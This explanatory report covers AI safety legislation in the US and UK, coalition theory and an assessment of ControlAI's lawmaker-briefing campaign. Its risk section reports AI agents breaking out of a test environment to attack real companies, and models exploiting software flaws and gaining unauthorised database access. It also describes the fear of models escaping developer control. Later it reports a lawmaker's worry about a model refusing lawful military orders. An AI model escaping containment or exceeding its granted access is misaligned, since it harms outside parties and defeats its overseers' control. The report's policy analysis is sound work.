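# How advocacy coalitions win cross-party support for AI safety laws and press governments to negotiate

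## What AI safety advocates ask of legislatures and governments

AI safety advocates are the groups, researchers and lawmakers who want binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Their demands range from requiring developers to publish their safety plans to an international agreement against building certain systems. They take these demands to legislatures, which make law, and to executives (the president and agencies in the United States, the prime minister and ministers in the United Kingdom), which run the government and conduct foreign policy.

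### The systems and the harms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects this test to cover only a handful of companies. Critics of an earlier Californian bill warned that a fixed threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's legislature partly accepted this criticism in the findings of its 2025 act, acknowledging that models behind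 the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too and may then need a further law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* still treats it as theoretical, but advocates say it could arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. They fear that nobody could correct a system that outmatches its overseers and pursues aims they never gave it. Legal definitions vary. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a UK bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel covers AI that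 could seriously damage the country's security. That definition might include a system that excels only at hacking.

Safety groups give priority to the harms that state laws call catastrophic risks. In Illinois the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* lists the qualifying causes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The evidence for these risks is uneven, but for cyberattacks it is now concrete. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, cites models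 that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies. Campaigners for a ban stress human extinction most, but there is no incident to examine, so the case for that risk rests on argument and expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade in a post quoted in Mondaq's UK commentary.

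### The demands, from mildest to strongest

**Disclosure and incident reporting.** Developers must publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities they treat as dangerous, how they test for them and what they do when they find them. They must also report serious incidents to a public authority, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers know too little. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma": regulating too early may entrench methods that do not work, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed, so a law that makes companies disclose information should improve the next law. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can track,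 in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Agreement across that distance and a retreat from stronger bills partly explain why disclosure is the demand that legislatures have enacted. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. Even the milder successor, SB 53, lost provisions after tech industry lobbying, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

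**Outside audits.** A published framework does little good if the company ignores it, so Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency will receive the full audit report, and the public will receive a redacted summary. However, the auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so the audit may catch broken commitments without flagging weak ones.

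**Emergency shutdown powers.** A shutdown power lets an official act on the information that disclosure and audits produce. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two versions before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The British government has rejected a kill switch. Mondaq's commentators concluded that such a switch needs international agreement on when and how to use it. That seems too strong, because a government can stop a data centre on its own territory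 even though it may not be able to stop a model running abroad.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term "pacing" for an option between shutdown and a full stop. On 30 November 2026 he proposed that government be able to block models it judges unsafe, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

**A development pause** is a temporary halt to building more capable systems. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, so the pause would reach well beyond the few models those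 laws cover. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports safety experts' reply that his proposed slowdown would not stop the most dangerous advances.

**A ban on superintelligence.** Unlike a pause, a ban does not end when a condition is met. The Sanders–Casar bill combines the two, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. Advocates of a ban disagree with developers who otherwise favour regulation. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent prohibition.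 The article adds that regulators would face the practical difficulty of deciding when gains across many different abilities add up to something illegal.

**A verified international agreement.** A national ban leaves foreign developers free to carry on. The American Sanders–Casar bill therefore calls for international agreements, and the British Sobel bill calls for a coalition under UK leadership. In a verified agreement, each party can check that the others are complying, for instance by inspecting data centres or tracing the chips that go into them. Without such checks, a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong incentive to cheat first. According to Mondaq's commentary, agreement is unlikely while states treat AI as part of a wider contest for power.

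### What is already law

As of early December 2026, the American laws that bind frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. New York's RAISE Act and part of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois framework and audit duties follow in 2028. (Law firms disagree about when Illinois incident reports begin. National Law Review gives 2028, while WSGR Data Advisor says most provisions other than the framework and audit duties start in 2027.) Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. According to Tam's late November survey, *United States*, Congress has enacted nothing comparable and the White House measures are voluntary. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Parts of the European Union's AI Act also require developers to assess and disclose risks.

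### Who can pass a law, and who can stop one

A US bill starts with a sponsor in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and other members may co-sponsor it. It then goes to a committee, where most bills stop because the chair never schedules a vote. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but they seldom do. Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. The House passes bills by simple majority, while in the Senate opponents can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends must start again in the next one. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders has said he will reintroduce his bill.

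The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A united party would still need four Republican senators to end debate, and 11 Republican senators plus about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, so advocates with stronger demands have reason to plan for a veto override. Committee politics is another obstacle. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business from them. One way around a hostile committee is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, to which members of both parties were trying in November to add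 limits on chip exports.

States can legislate until Congress overrides their laws, which is called preemption. The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

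Power in the United Kingdom is much more concentrated. Ministers sit in Parliament, usually at the head of a majority in the House of Commons, and Commons rules give government business priority at most sittings. Members who are not ministers get 13 Fridays a session for their bills, and a few opponents can talk a bill out unless 100 members vote to end the debate. The House of Lords can amend a government bill and delay it by about a year, but normally cannot block it. A private member's bill like Sobel's therefore has little chance without ministers' support, and serves mainly to draw attention and apply pressure. Members can also use select committees to question ministers and publish reports, and can threaten to rebel when the government's majority is thin. A British campaign succeeds when the government adopts its demand, because even a large number of sympathetic MPs cannot pass much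 without government support.

Neither Congress nor Parliament negotiates with foreign governments. A foreign government needs one counterpart who can make an offer, keep it confidential and change it quickly, and several hundred elected members cannot do that. In the United States, the president negotiates treaties, but ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents often avoid that requirement by making executive agreements, which a successor can usually drop. Congress also controls funding, passes any domestic law that a deal requires and can demand reports. British ministers negotiate under powers inherited from the Crown. Since 2010 they have had to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratification, and the Commons can block ratification by repeatedly voting against it. Robert Putnam's two-level game is a model of how such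 domestic constraints shape a negotiator's bargaining.

### The groups involved

AI safety groups focus mainly on catastrophic risk, but they differ over how much to ask for. ControlAI, which began in London, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence by briefing lawmakers one at a time. Encode, which students founded, has sought more modest measures. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists it as a source of the bill, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Two Washington groups have leaders from opposite parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, launched the Alliance for Secure AI in 2025.

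Conservative family organisations, including the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project, took up AI out of concern about children's safety, pornography and chatbots that imitate friendship. Their disputes with technology companies predate any concern about superintelligence.

Progressives' first concerns are corporate power and jobs. Sanders and Casar are the best-known figures, and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, is the main labour organisation involved. When a House bill in June 2026 proposed to freeze state laws on AI development for three years, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named labour unions and consumer advocates in its account of the backlash.

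AI companies appear on both sides of the debate. Anthropic has published proposals for binding rules, and both safety groups and some of the industry supported the Illinois law. But the rules would bind these companies, which have products to sell, and none of their proposals would end frontier development.

Industry-funded opponents mostly argue for one light national standard in place of many state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also makes a more modest argument, reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal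 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. This argument is weaker against the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

### Do these groups form a coalition?

The political scientist Paul Sabatier set out the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. To count as a coalition under this framework, people from many positions (legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists) must share a set of core beliefs about a policy and coordinate their actions to a significant degree over time. Sabatier sorted beliefs into three layers. "Deep core" beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust the state or the market. "Policy core" beliefs apply those values to one field, and cover what the problem is, how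 serious it is, what causes it and who should have authority over it. "Secondary" beliefs concern details such as a reporting deadline. Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together, and members can bargain over secondary ones without splitting it.

By that test the safety groups probably qualify as a coalition, since they agree on the problem and its cause even where they disagree about the remedy. An alliance of safety groups, family organisations and unions against preemption is a more doubtful case. One partner fears extinction, another harm to children and another lost wages, and they may share only a single demand. Sabatier's framework suggests that such an alliance would coordinate while the common threat lasts, then disagree over what to put in its place. But the partners may also all believe that elected governments, not the companies, should set the limits on AI, and a belief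 about who should hold authority belongs in the policy core. It is too early to tell which reading is right, because Sabatier recommended studying coalitions over a decade or more and most of these alliances date from 2025. They are already coalitions in the looser everyday sense of groups and lawmakers who coordinate to change a policy even when they agree on little else.

In this framework, Sabatier also held that major policy change seldom comes from persuasion alone and usually needs a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government, that shifts attention and power. The United States had both in 2026, with AI attacks in the summer and elections in November, so a law that passes in 2027 will not by itself show that the advocates' methods worked.

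## Recruiting lawmakers through briefings and public statements

Between shocks, advocates can rely only on persuasion, and ControlAI has published unusually full accounts of how it tries to persuade lawmakers. Its staff meet them one at a time, explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and ask each to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

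Almost all of these figures come from ControlAI or people close to it. The fullest assessment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded in part by ControlAI staff. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. They declare all of this as a conflict of interest and say they are publishing their analysis in parts so that outsiders can criticise it.

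### From a cold email to an amendment

The assessors describe the method as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action.

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work there, described the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and she turned to cold outreach. More parliamentarians agreed to meet than she had expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency business, and some peers have none, so a free 45-minute explanation was of some use to both. She followed up repeatedly with people who did not answer, and reports that nobody was angry. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested.

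Two ControlAI staff usually attend a briefing. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Some assumed that engineers program everything an AI system does, so she explains that developers do not write these systems' behaviour line by line. She attributes the extinction warning to the Nobel laureates, researchers and company heads who endorsed it in 2023, because a campaigner who makes the claim on her own authority has to prove it on the spot. She expected meetings with Labour and Conservative lawmakers to differ but found that they mostly did not. A lawmaker's technical background or earlier work on a related law mattered more than party.

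ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign its *Campaign Statement* when it briefs them. The British version reports that eminent people have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw the text early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Advocates still disagree about whether to lead with it.

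ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak publicly and to use their parliamentary powers. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing halfway through to ask what a single member could do, and García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she has since tried to raise practical next steps earlier. The assessors count 20 public statements on extinction risk that resulted from the briefings. They also credit the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026 and, in March, a cross-party amendment on emergency shutdown powers that ControlAI helped draft.

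### Why one signature might lead to another

ControlAI's theory depends on common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Fifty MPs could each privately worry about superintelligence but stay silent because each expects to look foolish alone. A published list of names shows them that others share their worry. Each new name also lowers the risk for the next signatory by making the list longer and more respectable.

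In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how people can join a collective action once enough others have. Suppose that 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the first person acts alone, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have acted. But if the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person acts, although the two groups are almost identical. A campaign that relies on this effect may therefore take off, or it may stall at a gap in the thresholds.

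García Martínez reports that support grew in three phases. The first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit. From ten to about 40 or 50, support grew in step with the number of briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and growth sped up. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

Dated totals allow a rough check. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and a third had signed, or about 24 in roughly the first six months of systematic briefing. ControlAI (2025) announced 85 supporters in early November and 90 on 11 November. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that the total passed 100 in the second week of December. The campaign therefore sped up, from roughly 4 signatures a month before mid-May to 11 a month from then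 until December, and the timing is compatible with García Martínez's account. But from December to early May 2026 it added only about 25 more, or 5 a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July, though he may have been repeating a rounded number.

This slowdown could mean that ControlAI had already reached most of the easily persuaded members, or that its staff of three had turned to debates and amendments. "Faster and faster" may fairly describe the speeches and press coverage, but not the list of names after December.

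Some politicians may have signed because their colleagues did, though the evidence is indirect. The assessors report that ControlAI held more than 160 meetings and that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Even if that rate applied to all 160, it would account for about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. The assessors credit only 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone. Something else brought in the other 40 or so, and a colleague's example is a reasonable guess. The published list is consistent with this, since it includes all four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens who won seats in 2024, but small parties whose members already agree with each other would produce the same pattern.

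Two field experiments in an American state legislature offer some support for the general idea. Adam Zelizer (2019), who ran them, found signs that legislators took cues from colleagues who had received a policy briefing. But García Martínez also names two causes outside the campaign, which are visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the pace of AI development. Nobody has separated their effect from that of the signatures.

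### Was the campaign unusually fast?

The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they could find. Two of the eight are poor comparisons because the people they signed up do not make national law. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months through an online form, more than 70 times ControlAI's rate.

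The rates below are the assessors' totals divided by time and by the number of staff working on Parliament. "MPs only" excludes the Lords and the devolved legislatures.

| Campaign | What lawmakers did | All lawmakers per year | Westminster only | MPs only | All, per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 94 | 70 | about 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 45 | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
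| People's Pledge | Backed an EU referendum | 87 | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | 17 | 17 | up to 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus (peak membership) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | 9 | 9 | unknown | 1–2 |

Zero Hour is probably the closest match to ControlAI in structure, as the assessors say, because both are small organisations asking parliamentarians to back a specific position. ControlAI recruited supporters twice as fast overall, but the gap is smaller among Westminster members, at 70 a year against Zero Hour's 45. The two campaigns recruited MPs at about the same rate, because 192 of Zero Hour's 246 supporters are MPs, while about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are peers. The MP count is the relevant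 one for winning votes in the Commons, but peers also matter for amending a government bill in the Lords.

The efficiency claim is weaker than the speed claim. The assessors write that direct briefing produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's pressure from constituents. But they put Zero Hour's parliamentary staff at between one and two people, and with one person its rate would be 45 a year, well above ControlAI's 31. If only Westminster members count, ControlAI's figure drops to 23, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. (Zero Hour also relies on volunteers, whose time this measure treats as free. ControlAI's figure likewise omits its six to twelve other employees, whose publicity work presumably helped.)

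The comparison also depends on the dates used. The assessors count from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September. Counting from then gives a Westminster rate of 56 a year over 20 months. Dividing the Big Ask's 412 names by the three and a half years it took to pass the Climate Change Act probably understates that campaign's rate. The names were on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that lapses when the session ends, so they probably arrived within the first 18 months, which would be about 275 a year. Zero Hour's average over five and a half years may also hide a quick start. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer, if the data exist.

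The assessors' estimate that ControlAI has reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians also seems too high. With 125 signatories, it implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of Westminster alone. The signatories include members of the devolved legislatures, so the total should too. Adding the 279 seats those legislatures then had lowers the share to about 7%.

The assessors respond to unfavourable comparisons with other campaigns by arguing that ControlAI had a harder job. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a sympathetic press. The Big Ask had support from Thom Yorke, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers. An MP gives up almost nothing by signing an early day motion. By contrast, the assessors found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement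 on extinction risk before ControlAI began, the US representative Ted Lieu.

This is a fair point about extinction, but less so about AI regulation in general. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. A Labour MP who signs is asking ministers to keep a promise the party has already made. The assessors still rate this as a "high" ask, the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour wanted support for an actual bill. ControlAI recruited lawmakers quickly for a group with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject, but the comparison does not show that briefing works better than other methods.

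### Who signed, and what they agreed to

ControlAI's published list of supporters names 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. Of the MPs, 25 were elected for Labour in 2024, three for the Conservatives and none for Reform UK. Most of the Conservative supporters are in the Lords, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. The coalition is therefore cross-party, but much less so in the Commons, which decides whether a government survives. Peers also risk less by signing, because voters and local parties can't remove them.

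Elections can quickly shrink a list of supportive lawmakers. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Scotland and Wales voted two days after the assessors counted ControlAI's supporters, so some of the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures have probably left office since.

The 48.5% conversion rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. Someone who gives 45 minutes to a stranger's warning about AI is probably more open to it than a colleague who deleted the email, so we can't use the rate to predict how the rest of Parliament would respond. But if self-selection explained everything, the rate should have fallen as ControlAI ran out of curious members, and instead it rose. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* relays an early count of 20 signatures from 60 meetings, or 33%, which Gabriel Alfour of the AI company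 Conjecture gave in an interview. ControlAI may have become more persuasive, or introductions from colleagues may have brought it friendlier listeners.

García Martínez disregards compliments from parliamentarians, who are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. She counts only actions, such as signing the statement, making an introduction or sponsoring an event. A signature is better evidence than a compliment, but it commits the signatory to fairly little, because the statement does not mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. García Martínez says that conversations moved on to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, and some have since called for a ban. The others have endorsed only binding regulation. Baroness Berger, who Ahmed says is leading the campaign in Parliament, told him that success for her would include serious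 investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, guardrails, and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Those goals are compatible with the statement, but they are quite different from stopping a technology.

Lawmakers who sign a campaign's statement may not vote for its proposals. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for an EU referendum, so the People's Pledge could cite votes as well as signatures. ControlAI's signatories had faced no comparable test when lgonza and the co-author wrote their assessment. The two concede this and say that many campaigns stall between parliamentary support and legislation. They also concede that some signatories might have reached the same view without ControlAI, but they argue that ControlAI is the most likely cause because parliamentarians had acknowledged extinction risk this strongly only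 in the UK. This is decent circumstantial evidence, although the 2023 summit had also made the UK unusual.

Even if the effect is real, the effort may not have been well spent. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argued that it is still unclear whether campaigning for an immediate moratorium does more good than quieter work, such as building support for the government's AI Security Institute and for better testing. The assessors' comparison does not resolve this, because all nine campaigns in it sought some kind of public support.

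### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has also briefed lawmakers outside Britain, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on something peculiar to Westminster. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), counted 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March 2026. The combined total for Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, with one staff member in each country.

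ControlAI's work with lawmakers has produced the most results in Canada. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who runs the work there, briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, according to ControlAI. The organisation has testified before two Senate and two House of Commons committees, and Miotti credits its work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, both long-standing AI safety organisations. Unlike private briefings, hearings put the arguments on the public record, but they do not oblige the government to act.

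The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes much further than the British one, asking Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators backed it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They included Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, and at least four Conservatives, according to the tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The assessors report that about 100 Canadian lawmakers were briefed in nine months, so roughly a third had signed, which is close to the early British rate even though the text is more demanding. This is the best sign so far that lawmakers will endorse an international ban.

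The campaign is at an earlier stage in Germany and the United States. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names Matthias David Mieves as a supporter, though one sentence still calls on Canada to negotiate, evidently a leftover. In Washington, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but there are no signatures yet.

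### An earlier attempt in Congress

Over two years, the Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, ran eight briefings on Capitol Hill and drafted a bill that would have required licences for the most dangerous AI systems. The bill did not become law. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills written by others, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft legislation. One of those edits expanded the powers of a safety office.

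The Center ran out of money in 2025. In an appeal for donations, Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, warned that it would close within 30 days and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. Green-Lowe thought this would also make things harder for later advocates. Former staff blame hasty hiring, disagreement over strategy, and funders who preferred research to advocacy. They also say they do not know how much the Center achieved.

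An accepted edit to a draft bill is closer to law than a signature on a public statement, but ControlAI measures success by signatories, so the Center, which collected none, achieved little by that measure. The two groups also had different audiences. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians in person, whereas the Center mostly met aides, who can put a sentence into a bill but cannot sign a public statement for a member of Congress. The Center's director estimated that an aide might have 20 or 30 minutes a year for any one AI proposal.

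### Do briefings and letters change votes?

Political scientists have tested lobbying by randomly choosing which legislators receive it. Daniel Bergan (2009) worked with advocacy groups in New Hampshire whose supporters emailed a random selection of state legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill. Legislators who received the emails were substantially more likely to vote for it. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole later found that phone calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished.

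Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four other experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect on legislators. This kind of influence is also easier in state politics. New Hampshire's 400 representatives have no personal staff, receive fewer emails than national legislators and face looser party discipline than British MPs.

ControlAI's supporters in the UK have sent more than 10,000 emails, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That seems weak compared with Bergan's result, but the legislators in his study were considering a particular bill, and Butler and Nickerson succeeded by telling representatives something they did not know about their own voters. Both studies suggest that constituents' emails would do more shortly before a vote on an AI amendment than in support of a general statement.

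Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) doubt that lobbying is mainly about changing minds, because lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. They argue that a sympathetic legislator supports more causes than they have time to pursue. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence makes it easier to work on one of those causes, so the legislator does more of it. The Center's accepted edits fit this account well. So does the British amendment, which ControlAI helped Alex Sobel draft after he was already a supporter. On this view, the list of signatories is most useful for finding the members worth helping.

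The value of this support depends on how much power these lawmakers have, and ministers decide which bills get government time. The assessors found at least 530 documented ministerial meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, companies and their allies accounted for 314 of 350 ministerial meetings on AI, and ControlAI had none. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office, and the assessors point out that ministers' diaries are not directly comparable with a backbench campaign.

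## Arguments that appeal to lawmakers of different parties

ControlAI starts its briefings with the risk of extinction, but many lawmakers already worry about AI for other reasons. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might block a lethal military action on moral grounds, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. No single bill would address all of these worries, and McGuire's conflicts with much of the safety work meant to make models refuse dangerous instructions.

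### The arguments and whom they reach

The argument that AI harms children probably appeals to the widest range of lawmakers. The GUARD Act, from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. It has 12 Senate co-sponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, and the libertarian magazine Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* rates it the most likely of the current AI bills to pass. Outside Congress, the Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026 with at least $10 million to spend on children's online safety, and held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill in its first two weeks. The argument holds only if chatbots seriously harm some children and companies will not prevent this unless the law makes them. Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides support the first premise, but they are allegations and can't show how common the harm is. The ban would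 also require every user to prove their age, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns could tie people's chatbot conversations to their identities.

For groups worried about frontier models, the bigger problem is that opponents can agree to child protections without accepting rules on catastrophic risk. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry-funded super PAC. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, that including child protections was the only way to get child-safety groups to support preempting state AI laws. That deal would protect children but could wipe out the state laws on catastrophic risk.

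Arguments about jobs appeal most to Democrats and unions. In 2026 the AFL-CIO and 39 other organisations signed a letter warning of discrimination, surveillance and economic insecurity at work (Economic Policy Institute, *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*). Two safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed. Some Republicans respond to the same argument. A bill from Hawley and two Virginia Democrats, Mark Warner and Tim Kaine, would require public companies to report every quarter how many workers they dismiss because of AI. The argument depends on a forecast that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and the bill would collect some of the missing data. Even if the forecast is correct, it is a more direct reason for labour protections than for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

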